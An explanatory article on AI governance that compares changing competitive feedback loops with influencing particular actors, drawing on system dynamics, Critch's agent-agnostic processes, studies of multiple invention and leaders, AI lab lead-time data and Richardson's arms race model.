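# Changing feedback loops rather than particular actors to influence the long-run outcomes of AI

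## What does it mean to act on a feedback loop instead of an actor?

Changing feedback loops rather than particular actors is an approach to governing artificial intelligence (AI). Its supporters hold that the long-run effects of AI depend less on individual companies, leaders or AI systems than on processes, such as competition, that continue whoever takes part in them. A feedback loop is a chain of causes through which a change in one quantity comes back to affect that same quantity. Supporters try to find the loops that sustain a harmful process and change them, for instance through rules that bind all competitors. The more familiar alternative is to directly influence the choices of a particular actor, which may be a person, company, state or AI system. The feedback-loop approach took its present form in writing on AI risk between 2019 and 2021. It draws partly on system dynamics, a method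 for studying feedback in organisations that dates from the 1950s.

### One decision, two explanations

In September 2023 the AI company Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework of if-then commitments to apply stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy set out the safeguards each capability level required and included a commitment to pause development. In February 2026 Anthropic issued a third version, which dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described this change as a move from a binary trigger to more flexible responses.

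One explanation is that any company that keeps such a pledge falls behind. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes him alongside the policy document, in which Anthropic argues that if one developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. If that is right, different leaders would have faced the same choice. The natural remedy is a law or an agreement that imposes the same safeguards on every developer, so that a company can keep them without falling behind.

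The other explanation concerns the people in charge. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises that others had relied on, and that outsiders can now only decide whether to trust its leaders' judgement. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, who recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy would hold Anthropic to its commitments even if it later wanted to abandon them. Mowshowitz also notes that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, was not at the company when it made the commitments. People who accept this explanation will favour different leaders, stronger board oversight, or heavier penalties for breaking promises.

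Neither explanation fits the record neatly. Anthropic (2026), announcing the new version, blamed unclear capability tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements that one company can hardly meet alone. Unclear tests would be a problem even for a company with no rivals. Karnofsky, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that a substantial voluntary pause was "not a core goal" of such policies, so on his account competition did not defeat a plan to pause. Mowshowitz accepts that the press's emphasis on competitive pressure "doesn't seem wrong", though he finds it oversimplified. A company also has an interest in an explanation under which no company could have acted otherwise. And Anthropic's 2023 policy helped start a process that involved its competitors. Within a few months, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks. Anthropic had hoped for such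 a "race to the top", in which companies have reasons to strengthen their safeguards.

### Stocks, flows, gain and delay

System dynamics has terms for stating such explanations more exactly. A stock is a quantity that accumulates, such as the money in a savings account or the heat in a room. A flow is the rate at which a stock rises or falls. A feedback loop exists when the level of a stock affects its own flow.

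A reinforcing loop amplifies the change that started it. Compound interest is an example, because more money earns more interest, which adds more money. A balancing loop counteracts the change that started it. A thermostat is part of one, because when the room cools, the heating comes on and warms it again. The gain of a loop is the change that returns after one pass round it, divided by the change that entered. An extra deposit of €100 at 5 per cent earns €5 in a year, so the gain is 0.05 per yearly pass. Suppose an open window cools a room to 2 degrees below the thermostat's setting, and the heating makes up half of any gap every ten minutes. The heating warms the room by 1 degree in the first ten minutes, so the gain is −0.5 per ten-minute pass. The minus sign means that the returning change is in the opposite direction to the original one.

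If x is the deviation (the extra money, or the gap in degrees) and g the gain, both cases follow the same rule:

xₙ₊₁ = (1 + g) · xₙ

The deposit grows to €105, then €110.25, and doubles in about 14 years. The temperature gap in the room shrinks from 2 degrees to 1, then to 0.5.

Delay can make a feedback loop unstable, even if the same correction would work well when prompt. If the thermostat responds to a temperature reading that is ten minutes old, the heating stays too strong for too long, and the room overshoots by half a degree before it settles. With a gain of −1, the heating would close the whole gap in one pass if there were no delay, but with a ten-minute delay the room swings between 2 degrees too cold and 2 degrees too warm without ever settling.

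In these examples, acting on the loop means turning the dial or changing the interest rate. Opening a window cools the room until the heating makes up the loss, but turning the dial changes the temperature to which the heating returns the room. A withdrawal lowers the savings balance once, while a lower interest rate slows its growth in every later year.

In a simplified race between AI companies, one company drops a week of safety testing to release a model sooner, and its rivals shorten their own testing in response, which leads the first company to cut further. Each cut prompts only one response, whereas a deposit earns interest every year. If the gain, g, is below 1, the first company's cuts add up to its first cut multiplied by 1/(1 − g).

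| Gain of the loop | Total cut after a first cut of one week | If someone halves the first cut | If someone halves the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 weeks | 2.5 weeks | 1.7 weeks |
| 0.1 | 1.1 weeks | 0.6 weeks | 1.05 weeks |

The numbers are invented, but in general the case for acting on a loop depends on how strong it is. Weakening the loop achieves more than restraining the company that moves first when the gain is high, but restraining that company achieves nearly everything when the gain is low. At a gain of 1 or more, companies keep cutting testing until none remains, and the size of the first cut affects only how soon that happens.

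The gain in turn depends on structural drivers, which are features of the relations among actors that push outcomes in one direction regardless of who the actors are. In the testing example, one such driver is how quickly customers move to whichever model comes out first.

### Robust agent-agnostic processes

The most direct statement of the approach for AI is AI researcher Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), written for people who study existential risk from AI, chiefly the risk of human extinction. "Multipolar" describes a world with many powerful AI-enabled actors rather than one. Critch was interested in outcomes that no single person, company or machine causes. He defined a robust agent-agnostic process as a process among many agents that tends to play out regardless of which agents carry out which steps.

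Critch's example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because, if one walker gets distracted, the others keep going and that person tries to rejoin them. It is agent-agnostic because it hardly matters who walks at the front and takes more responsibility for the route, and people can trade places along the way. Critch adds that someone who wants to keep just one member of the group away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere. The others expect that person to stay with them, so anyone who leaves alone is under pressure to rejoin, and changing the group's plan removes that pressure.

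The example is more benign than the cases Critch has in mind. The walkers presumably want dinner, so they consent to the process, and it is robust largely because they share that aim. In a race that weakens safety standards, every participant may dislike the result. Critch counts such a race as an agent-agnostic process because a company that tries to keep its standards falls behind, whatever its leaders prefer.

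He proposes that a process of this kind is probably robust because a control loop keeps it going. In engineering, a control loop normally means a balancing loop like the thermostat's. Competition appears to combine a balancing loop with a reinforcing one. A company that produces more slowly than its rivals loses business until it speeds up or shrinks, which corrects departures from the common pace. Meanwhile, each company that speeds up raises the pace the others must match, so the common pace keeps rising. Part of this happens through selection, in which some practices spread because organisations that lack them shrink, fail or copy them.

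Critch argues that someone who has identified such a loop can predict some features of the future, and act to change them, without knowing exactly how they will come about. Similarly, someone who knows a thermostat's setting can predict a room's temperature without knowing which window someone will open. Critch's own example is a set of fictional stories about automated companies, the "Production Web", in which managers lose their jobs before engineers in one version and after them in another. In both, competitive pressure to produce leads to more automation and less human control.

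A prediction of this sort gives the direction of events, but not when they will happen, in what order, or who will be involved. It holds only while the loop is strong enough to overcome whatever opposes it. The stories make the idea easy to grasp, but Critch wrote them with similar endings, so they are not evidence that real competition would lead to the same outcome from different starting points.

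Critch presents his agent-agnostic view as a complement to the agent-focused one. He compares the two with biology and chemistry, which give compatible descriptions of the same human body at different levels. If automated companies came to push people aside, an agent-focused analyst would say that many agents each played a significant part, and would try to give all of them strong preferences against marginalising humanity. An agent-agnostic analyst would say that competitive pressure excluded people from control, and would try to reduce that pressure and make the companies deal with each other more cooperatively. Critch calls both kinds of intervention valuable and "arguably necessary". He concedes that nobody has yet worked out how much competitive pressure is tolerable in a given industry, or what evidence would convince those involved that a new arrangement was more cooperative.

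He also notes that such processes can be beneficial. His examples include competition among private regulators to find better ways of managing AI risks, and the routines of high-reliability organisations, which keep preventing accidents as employees come and go.

### Where the approach comes from

Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded system dynamics in the 1950s. One of his first problems came from General Electric, whose managers could not explain why their appliance factories in Kentucky ran extra shifts in some years and laid off many workers a few years later. Forrester traced the firm's rules for hiring and inventory and found that they would produce such swings even if orders stayed constant. The managers were responding sensibly to the figures they had, but delays between their decisions and the results caused the instability. Donella Meadows,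 who worked in the same tradition, later popularised the idea of leverage points, places in a system where a small change produces a large change in its behaviour.

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that AI policy analysts had sorted risks into only misuse, where people use AI for harmful ends, and accidents, where AI systems behave in unintended ways. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, and so to the motives of a wrongdoer or the competence of an engineer. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which assumes that in many situations changing one agent's behaviour would leave the risk basically unchanged. They compared such situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set off the slide.

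Zwetsloot and Dafoe apply the perspective in two directions. First, AI can change the situation in which people make decisions. If it helped states find one another's hidden nuclear missiles, for example, even a defensively minded government would feel pressure to strike early in a crisis, and the resulting war need not involve any AI weapons. Second, existing incentives can shape how people build and use AI. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person in 2018, commentators at first blamed its vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to prevent the crash by emergency braking. Uber's engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cuts to their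 unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that better engineering might have helped, but so would a change in those pressures.

The Uber case is an accident with structural causes, so it counts as both an accident risk and a structural risk. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) treat structure as a way of looking at any risk rather than as a separate list of risks. We can ask how much incentives contribute to a given risk and how much changing them would reduce it, but on their view it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural.

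Clarke and Whittlestone also describe the avalanche comparison as essentially the same idea as Critch's. The two overlap because in both cases many different actors could bring about the result, but any one of many hikers on a steep slope might set off an avalanche without any feedback among them. Critch remarks that Zwetsloot and Dafoe pay little attention to the loops that make such processes persist. When many actors can independently cause the same harm, a safeguard has to cover all of them, but when their responses to one another sustain the process, weakening those responses may be enough.

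In his 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch", Scott Alexander asks who perpetuates a system that everyone hates. He uses Moloch, a name borrowed from an Allen Ginsberg poem, as a figure of speech for competition in which those who sacrifice some shared value get ahead, until their rivals must do the same. Critch says the essay arguably belongs among earlier examples of agent-agnostic thinking, though its link to AI risk is less direct, and that his own stories reminded some of his peers of Moloch.

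### The main disagreement

Few people in this debate deny that both loops and actors matter. They disagree about where effort will achieve most. Critch suspects that shutting down particular AI systems or companies, or aligning them so that they do what the people they serve want, will not be enough to stop some dangerous processes, and might even be harder than changing the structure around them. Researchers who put alignment first reply that systems which really served their owners would have every reason to warn them of a ruinous race and help them negotiate a way out, so success with each system would make the collective problem much easier. Others would concentrate on a few decisive actors, arguing that only a handful of companies and governments control the most capable systems. Mowshowitz sees more hope in an AI company that takes a particular stand now than in one that promises to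 take a stand later. Changing a loop also requires actors. Zwetsloot and Dafoe list what a working international norm would need, including agreement on where to draw the lines, technical means to monitor them and political means to punish those who cross them. Particular governments would have to provide all of this. Much of the dispute is therefore about facts, namely how soon another company or leader takes over the same role when one changes course, and whether the result stays the same.

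## How can one tell whether an outcome depends on who acts?

One way to tell is a substitution test, in which one imagines that an actor is absent, or that someone with different aims holds the same position, and works out whether the outcome changes, by how much and for how long. The answer depends on how one describes the outcome. Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent in February 1876, a few hours before his competitor Elisha Gray reached the patent office (Potter 2025, *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*). Without Bell, people would probably have had telephones at about the same time, but ownership of the patent did depend on who acted. Bell's company and Western Union, which held the rights to Gray's invention, spent millions of dollars fighting over the patent until Bell won in 1879.

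The size and duration of an actor's effect matter because many outcomes recover gradually. Suppose a company that supplies a fifth of the market for some risky service withdraws, and rivals fill half of the remaining gap every quarter. This is a balancing loop with a gain of −0.5 per quarter. The missing supply shrinks from 20 per cent of the market to 10, then to 5, and is close to 1 per cent after a year. The withdrawal reduces supply for some months, which may be enough if the danger is temporary, but its effect on the market five years later is negligible.

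### Three reasons why nothing changes

Replacing one actor with another may leave the outcome unchanged for three reasons. First, others may fill the role, as when one translator turns down a job and another accepts it. Second, selection may remove actors who deviate. A supermarket can pay farmers twice the going price for a while, but if its customers leave for cheaper shops, it must either stop or close. Third, all actors may face the same constraint. No airline flies passengers from London to Sydney in four hours, because no airliner can fly that fast.

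The reasons call for different remedies, and each leaves its own traces.

| Why the outcome stays the same | What happens after a substitution | What would change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Others fill the role | Rivals or newcomers expand into the gap | Restraining everyone who could step in, or making it less rewarding to do so |
| Selection removes those who deviate | The new actor behaves differently, then loses ground or starts to copy its rivals | Changing which behaviour pays |
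| Everyone faces the same constraint | The new actor behaves like the old one from the start | Changing the constraint |

A shared constraint can make actors behave alike without any feedback loop. Each of the airlines would fly at the same speed even if it were the only one. An analyst who attributes similar behavior to competition may therefore look for a loop that does not exist.

More than one reason can apply at once, as when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Its point about less careful rivals is a claim that others would fill its role, while the unclear capability tests it also cited would constrain any developer, even one without rivals. A treaty that bound every company would help with the rivals but would not make the tests clearer.

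Because nobody can rerun history without Bell or Anthropic, researchers have looked for cases in which several people did the same thing independently, and for cases in which chance removed someone from power.

### Inventions with more than one inventor

*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that several people made independently at about the same time. Kelly (2010) describes how the two sociologists searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. Five men had claims to the invention of the steamboat, and at least six said they were the first to apply electricity to railways. Ogburn and Thomas suggested that the electric railroad was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed.

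Robert Merton, another sociologist, had found 261 examples of multiple discovery by 1961. He noted that scholars had been independently describing the pattern since at least the early nineteenth century, which made the idea itself a multiple discovery. His *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* gives two conditions under which a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable": the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated, and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem.

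Lists like these leave out inventions that only one person made, so they cannot show how common independent discovery is. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gathers studies that also count work done by only one person or team. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If the average respondent was halfway through a project, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5 per cent. Structural biologists deposit almost every protein model in a shared database, often before publication, so one can see when two teams have worked on the same protein. Between 1999 and 2017 this happened for 2.9 per cent of proteins. Among 6.3 million American patents, officials decided only 1,329 disputes about who had invented something first, equal to 0.02 per cent of the patents.

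Clancy uses these rates to estimate what would happen if the original discoverer gave up. If the chance that someone else publishes the idea is p in any year, the chance that nobody has done so after 20 years is

(1 − p)²⁰

If an idea has a 2 per cent chance of being found each year, the probability that nobody else finds it within 20 years is 67 per cent. At 3 per cent a year, it is 54 per cent. On these figures, most ideas would not be found by someone else within two decades. The calculation assumes that the yearly chance stays constant and is the same for every idea. The second assumption is certainly wrong. In the protein data, the most popular group of related proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If an important idea has a 10 per cent chance each year, the probability that nobody else finds it within 20 years falls to 12 per cent.

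Potter took about 190 inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of inventions with a profound and lasting effect, and searched the history of each for other inventors. He found at least one other serious attempt or workable description for 105 of them. More than one inventor succeeded or came close for 72, or 38 per cent, a share that varied little between decades or between electrical, chemical, mechanical and medical inventions. Seven men in four countries, for example, discovered stainless steel independently.

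The two sets of figures are consistent if many people pursue the obvious prizes and few pursue anything else. Clancy concludes that the main trunk of science and technology would survive the loss of almost any individual, but the branches and twigs would not. He thinks the ideas that depend most on particular individuals are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. Potter finds weak evidence against this, because his list includes such inventions and still has a high rate of multiples. Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, notes that inventions that really did have a single inventor often came from an accident or an error in an experiment. An invention can also come late even when all its ingredients are available. According to a passage by Potter that (Roughly) Daily reprints, the scientific and technical forerunners of the maser, the laser's predecessor, were available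 for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them.

The telephone would have arrived without Bell, but even when a technology's timing doesn't depend on who builds it first, its safety features, owners and rules may. For anyone who wants to influence a technology, these details may matter more than whether it arrives.

### Leaders who died in office

Inventors often compete to do the same thing, whereas national leaders can choose between different things. The difference leaders make is harder to measure, because they often lose office because of how the economy is doing. Comparing growth before and after an election therefore reveals little about the effect of changing leaders. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, since the timing of such deaths is unrelated to the economy.

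Their data covered 1,108 leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 105 died in office. They set aside 28 assassinations, which economic trouble might have provoked, and had enough data on growth for 57 of the other 77 deaths. For each one, they compared average growth in the five years before the death with that in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. Growth goes up and down anyway, so they divided the variance of these changes by the variance expected from the country's ordinary fluctuations and called the ratio J. If leaders made no difference, J would be about 1, but it was 1.31.

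To turn J into an effect on growth, they used a formula that amounts to

θ = s · √[(J − 1) / (T · (1 − ρ))]

Here θ is the effect of one standard deviation of leader quality, roughly the difference between an average leader and one who is better than five in six. The standard deviation of yearly growth, s, was 6 percentage points, T is the five-year window, and ρ is the correlation between the quality of one leader and the next. If the quality of successive leaders is uncorrelated, ρ is 0 and θ is about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. Over ten years, that would make a country about 16 per cent richer than it would otherwise have been.

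As a check, Jones and Olken repeated the analysis with dates five or six years before the real deaths and found no unusual changes in growth. Growth also did not predict when leaders would die. The leaders in the sample were on average eight years older than other leaders, but otherwise broadly similar.

Jones and Olken found that the effect was 2.1 percentage points a year for autocrats, but they could detect none for democratic leaders. It was strongest among autocrats who had no political parties or legislature to restrain them. They also found no effect in the poorest countries, and speculate that a weak state may leave even an autocrat with little influence. The sharpest change they describe is in Mozambique, where national income fell by an average of 7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel, who had nationalised private land. After his death it grew by 2.4 per cent a year under a successor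 who turned to markets and made peace with the insurgents.

The result for democracies could mean two things. Courts, parliaments and parties may leave any leader little room to affect growth, in which case θ is near zero. Or leaders may be able to affect growth, but elections keep choosing people of similar quality, so that ρ is near 1 and the effect stays hidden. Jones and Olken acknowledge this second possibility. The difference matters to anyone hoping to bring an unusual candidate to power, because that candidate might achieve a great deal if past leaders merely resembled one another, but will achieve no more than they did if institutions constrain every leader.

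The answer may also differ between outcomes within the same regime. Inflation changed after autocrats died, but the frequency of wars did not noticeably change. Wars are so rare, though, that 57 deaths might be too few to reveal an effect.

Even where leaders matter, it may be hard to tell which ones are good. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) estimated how much individual leaders contributed to growth and found that few had a statistically significant effect. Someone who proposes to replace a leader needs to know that the next one will do better, and growth figures are rarely enough to tell.

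By analogy, a founder who controls an AI company's board may influence it more than a chief executive whom shareholders can dismiss. But even a company with no internal checks on its leader faces external ones. It may lose customers, staff or investors if it departs too far from what its competitors do, whereas countries in the second half of the twentieth century seldom ceased to exist because they grew slowly.

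### When competition narrows the choices

Over longer periods, states have disappeared or have had to copy their rivals to survive. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who later wrote with Zwetsloot on structural risks, used this pattern to defend a moderate form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Critics of this view reply that people choose at every step what to build and how to use it.

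Dafoe proposed a mechanism, "military-economic adaptationism", through which both could be right. Societies compete for wealth and military power. Those that adopt technologies and institutions that increase either one tend to grow, and they conquer the others, outspend them or set an example that the others copy. Each society may choose freely, but after enough rounds of competition the surviving choices look much alike, which counts as selection under the substitution test.

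The most important limit on the claim is scale. Over centuries and across many societies, selection has time to work and it hardly matters who made which decision, but particular people decide a great deal over a few years in one company or ministry. A historian who follows the engineers and officials behind one weapon will find many choices, while one who compares all the armies of a continent over 200 years will find that they ended up with similar weapons. The mechanism also works only if those who decline a technology lose ground to competitors. A society can decline a technology for as long as it likes if it has no strong rivals or if the technology adds little to wealth or power.

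The research group AI Impacts has collected cases in which people held back from technologies that seemed to offer large gains, including geoengineering, nuclear power, and challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers to get vaccine results sooner. Public opposition, regulation and professional ethics were apparently enough to stop or slow these technologies, which is evidence against the view that a profitable technology is bound to spread. The cases are weaker evidence against Dafoe, because a country that forbids challenge trials gets some vaccines later but does not lose territory or export markets to a country that allows them. Nuclear power comes closer to a counterexample because cheap electricity helps an economy compete, but a country can pay more for its power for decades without collapsing. Stronger evidence against Dafoe would be a technology that gave a decisive advantage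 over rivals and that every major power still refused for a long time.

Dismissing every case in this way would be too easy. In *No True Scotland*, criticalmaas argues for a permissive rule about which historical cases count as evidence on whether technologies converge. The essay gathers surprising differences between the technologies of premodern societies and suggests that more paths were open than people usually assume. It also questions whether these cases are relevant to the modern era. Today's states and companies watch each other closely and can copy each other quickly, which probably makes Dafoe's mechanism stronger.

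AI appears to broadly meet his conditions, since governments and companies expect it to increase both wealth and military power. That supports a prediction that someone will develop capable AI systems, but not a prediction of when they will do so, how the systems will be designed or what safeguards they will have. Those may depend on what a few organisations do over a few years.

### How quickly do AI companies replace one another?

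Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score for each AI model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the lead has changed hands 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in early 2024, and that the median model led for about seven weeks.

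If another company produces a better model seven weeks later, the best available model is then as good as it would have been without the previous leader. By this measure the leading company is highly replaceable. But the 17 changes are changes of model, and some may be from one model to another by the same company. Globaia, which uses the same index, counts 12 times that the record passed from one lab to another. The two counts may cover different periods, so one cannot simply subtract them, but companies evidently hold the lead for longer than single models do. Some leads may also be too small to mean much on a composite score.

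The economist Brad DeLong notes in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI* that in the summer of 2023 OpenAI had the best model and an enormous advantage in users. If economies of scale and learning from experience had been strong enough, its programmers should have used these advantages to increase their lead. "It simply did not happen," he writes. Since GPT-4, at least, any reinforcing loop between leading and improving has been too weak to keep OpenAI's rivals from catching up.

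A second measure is how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the models, and no company can withdraw them later. The lag therefore shows how long a capability stays under its first owner's control. Epoch AI earlier estimated the average lag at three months. It puts the average since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

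For some skills the lag is longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives 6–7 months for cyber capabilities as of October 2026, and about 7 months for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. On that basis, a lag measured at four months could be nearly eight. The post also mentions that private tests can overstate the gap, because testers often use outside companies to host the open models, and faulty hosting can make a model look worse than it is.

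A safeguard that only the leading developers apply would therefore keep a capability out of general circulation for four to eight months. That is long enough to fix some software flaws before attackers can exploit them, but far too short to pass most legislation.

### What the lag leaves out

These figures probably make leading companies look more replaceable than they are, because followers learn from leaders. A follower that sees a working model knows that such a model is possible and roughly what it costs. It can also read the leader's papers, hire its staff and train its own model on the leader's outputs. Suppose a follower matches the leader after four months but would have needed ten without this help. If the leader had never existed, the capability would have arrived six months later than the observed lag suggests.

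It is possible to make the same mistake with inventions. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways to vulcanise rubber, but Hancock apparently began only after obtaining a sample of Goodyear's rubber and working out how it was made. Potter tried to exclude such cases from his count because the second inventor might never have started without the first.

During the First World War, scientists on each side had little access to the other side's journals, and the share of their citations going to enemy papers fell by 85 per cent. In a study that Clancy reports, the titles of papers from the two sides grew less alike with every year of the war. If the same discoveries would be made whoever did the research, the separated groups should have kept making the same ones. Likewise, after the Cold War the mathematician Persi Diaconis found that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work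 on a kind of problem that had puzzled him for 20 years. Clancy adds that it is far from clear that the end of this isolation had a dramatic effect on the quality of mathematics, perhaps because each side had already found or heard of the most important results.

The lag could also make leaders look less replaceable than they are. If a leading AI company closed, rivals would take on many of its engineers and customers and much of its computing power, and might advance faster than before. When several companies are close together at the front, followers can also learn from the ones that remain. The lag therefore underestimates the delay most when the whole group of leaders is removed. Removing one might delay the field by a few weeks, while removing them all might delay it by far more than the lag of the best open-weight model.

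Further down the supply chain, replacement takes much longer. Training and running advanced AI systems requires specialised chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the leading ones. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch company that is the only supplier of the machines that print the chips' finest patterns. Chip design is more open to competition. Nvidia dominates it, but Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs. Google's partner Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65 per cent more than in the quarter before, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But TSMC makes both companies' chips, so a buyer who switches from Nvidia to Google still depends on TSMC.

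China has strong reasons to build a substitute and has spent heavily on one. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre in Inner Mongolia that uses Huawei's Ascend chips has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The comparison covers only two sites, and it reflects both the supply of chips and the owners' budgets. Still, a new chip factory takes years to build and longer to run well, whereas the lead among AI models can change in weeks. TSMC, ASML and the governments that can regulate them are therefore among the named agents whose decisions would be hardest for others to undo.

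### Choosing between the actor and the loop

Influencing or replacing an actor makes sense if the outcome then stays different for long enough to achieve the purpose, and if there is good reason to think the substitute will do better. In a military crisis, the difference may need to last a few days, and a single autocrat's decision can last that long. When a developer holds back a model so that others can repair the software flaws the model has found, the difference needs to last a few months, which is about as long as open-weight models take to catch up.

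If D is shorter than N, interventions should target whatever restores the outcome. When others fill the role or selection works against those who deviate, this means weakening the loop, for instance by making it less profitable to take over what a cautious company gives up. When everyone faces the same constraint, there may be no loop to weaken, and interventions should address the constraint itself, for instance by improving tests of dangerous capabilities.

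Targeting both the feedback loop and particular actors makes sense when an actor can change the loop, as a government or a chip supplier sometimes can, or when restraining an actor allows time for a slower reform. Suppose a rule that binds every developer would take 18 months to agree, and restraining the leading developers would delay a dangerous capability by six months. The restraint would be worthwhile, but it would still leave a year in which neither measure protects anyone.

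## How are feedback loops mapped, measured and ranked?

Analysts map a feedback loop by drawing how a few quantities affect one another. To measure it, they turn the drawing into equations and compare the results with data. An arms race between two countries is a simple example, which the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson modeled with two short equations.

### From a question to a diagram

The analyst first chooses an outcome and a time span, such as the military strength of two hostile neighbours over the next 20 years. This choice determines what belongs in the model. Warships take years to build, so the analyst can treat the size of a navy as fixed over six months but has to model how it changes over 20 years. The analyst then lists the stocks, which in this example are the arms each country holds, and the flows that raise or lower them, which are purchases and retirements.

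Next, the analyst draws arrows from causes to effects and gives each arrow a sign. A plus sign means that a rise in the cause makes the effect higher than it would otherwise have been, and a minus sign means that it makes the effect lower. The finished drawing is a causal loop diagram. For the arms race it contains three loops:

- A's arms → (+) B's arms → (+) A's arms
- A's arms → (−) A's further purchases → (+) A's arms
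- B's arms → (−) B's further purchases → (+) B's arms

A loop is balancing if it has an odd number of minus signs and reinforcing otherwise. The rivalry is therefore a reinforcing loop, while the expense of keeping an arsenal creates a balancing loop for each country.

The signs on a diagram show the direction of each effect but not its strength. The same diagram describes two countries that settle at a modest level of arms and two that keep arming until one goes bankrupt. To tell these cases apart, the analyst has to estimate how much each country responds to the other and how long the response takes. Spending figures can help, and sometimes a government announces the rule it follows. Before the First World War, Britain's policy was to keep a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined.

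With these estimates, a computer can simulate the model by repeatedly calculating the flows from the current stocks and updating the stocks. The last step is to test the model against data not used to build it, for instance by estimating the responses from 20 years of spending and predicting the next ten. A model with enough adjustable numbers can reproduce almost any past series, so a good fit to the original data is weak evidence that the model is right.

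### Richardson's arms race

Richardson was a Quaker who began writing equations about the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives the pair that made him known among students of conflict:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the arms of countries A and B, and the left-hand sides are their rates of change. k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. Richardson called a and b "fatigue", the restraint from the burden of a country's own arms. He called g and h "grievance", a constant push to arm regardless of the rival's arms.

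Arms stop changing when both rates are zero, which happens at

x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl)

y = (ah + lg) / (ab − kl)

If A acquires one more unit, B eventually adds l/b units, and A then adds k/a units for each of those. The gain of the rivalry loop is therefore kl/(ab). When ab exceeds kl, the gain is below 1, so each round of responses is smaller than the last and both countries' holdings level off.

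Suppose a and b are 1, k and l are 0.9, g and h are 1, and time is measured in years. Each country then settles at 10 units of arms. If neither reacted to the other, each would hold only 1 unit, so the loop accounts for nine tenths of the arms. The table shows where the countries settle after various changes.

| Change | A's arms | B's arms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Halve A's grievance | 7.4 | 7.6 | 15 |
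| Remove A's grievance | 4.7 | 5.3 | 10 |
| Cut A's reaction to 0.8 | 6.4 | 6.8 | 13.2 |
| Cut both reactions to 0.8 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Raise both reactions to 1.1 | grows without limit | grows without limit | – |

Halving A's grievance targets only one actor, yet B disarms almost as much as A. The loop multiplies reductions as well as increases, so a strong loop can make influencing a single country more worthwhile.

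Cutting both reactions by a ninth achieves as much as removing A's grievance entirely. Which is better depends on how hard each would be. If A's grievance is about a small strip of land that B could return, a settlement may be easier than the inspections and treaties needed to make both countries react less. If hostility to B keeps A's government in power, the grievance may be impossible to remove.

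The fourth row of the table is harder to classify because it is a decision by a particular actor that also weakens the loop. A decides alone to react less to B's purchases, and the total falls further than if A had halved its grievance.

When both reactions rise to 1.1, the gain exceeds 1. The equations still have an equilibrium at −10 units each, but no country can hold a negative quantity of arms, and the model moves away from that point. Starting from 10 units, each country would have about 44 after ten years. If both grievances disappeared at the start, each would still have about 27, and its stock would be growing by a tenth every year, so only a change in the reactions or in fatigue could stop the race.

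A one-off cut to a stock, by contrast, keeps arms lower for years but has no permanent effect. Suppose A scraps half its 10 units while every number in the equations stays the same. After a year, A has rebuilt to 7.4 and B has come down to 8.1. After ten years, both have about 9.1, and they eventually return to 10.

### Finding the dominant loop

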